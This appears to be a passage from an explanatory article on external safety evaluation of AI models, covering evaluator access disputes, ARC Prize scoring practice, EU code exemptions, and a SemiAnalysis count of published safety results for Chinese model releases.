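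The same dispute over a dangerous-capability evaluation would be serious. The developer could exempt the evaluator's account from data retention during the test, or let the evaluator run the model on a closed system that both sides trust. Public questions are a weaker alternative because the developer may have trained its model on them, which the private set exists partly to detect. Public scores normally still give a fair idea of private ones, since the foundation expects scores on the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 to be within 3 percentage points of each other.

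A refusal like this also raises the question of when the exemption in the EU code should apply. A company that wants to hire an outside evaluator but finds none qualified has a valid reason to claim it. If a qualified evaluator is willing but can't accept the company's data policy, the company has helped cause the gap and should not get the exemption. Otherwise, a company could avoid an unwelcome test by writing terms that no careful evaluator would sign.

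Even a willing evaluator may not supply what a gate needs. The ARC Prize Foundation bases each score on a single run and spends at most $10,000 on it, which suits a leaderboard but leaves a score near a threshold uncertain. It can publish up to 30 days after a model's release. It handles gaps better than most, with a policy of disclosing and explaining when it omits a result for one of a model's reasoning levels, for example because requests kept timing out.

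### Unpublished does not mean untested

Without such explanations, outsiders can't tell a test that nobody ran from one that nobody published. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express reports the results:

- For 31 releases, or 3.6%, the researchers found a published safety result for that specific model.
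- Only nine of those results, or 1.1% of all releases, were available at or before launch.
- For 813 releases, they found no safety disclosure at all.

These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have tested many more models privately. China's rules for public chatbots give them a reason to, since providers must assess safety and file the results with the regulator before launch. Nine releases definitely had a result by launch, and the other 848 are unknown. Under the method for counting unfinished tasks, the share of models tested before launch could therefore be anywhere from 1.1% to 100%.

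The count also treats every release alike. It covers almost six years and probably contains many small models and minor variants that needed no test for dangerous capabilities. It includes no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show that Chinese companies publish less, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their major models.

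SemiAnalysis counted any specific safety result, including tests for toxic language or privacy. More worryingly, it found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It also found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks based on what a model can do. Developers may still run such tests privately, but they have less reason to if no regulator or customer asks for the results.

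A business that wants to build on one of these models has its own deployment gate. If it finds no published result, it can ask the developer for the test report and the exact version tested, or run the evaluation itself. If it can't get that information or run the evaluation, it should treat the result as missing, even if the model got a perfect score that the developer hasn't shared.
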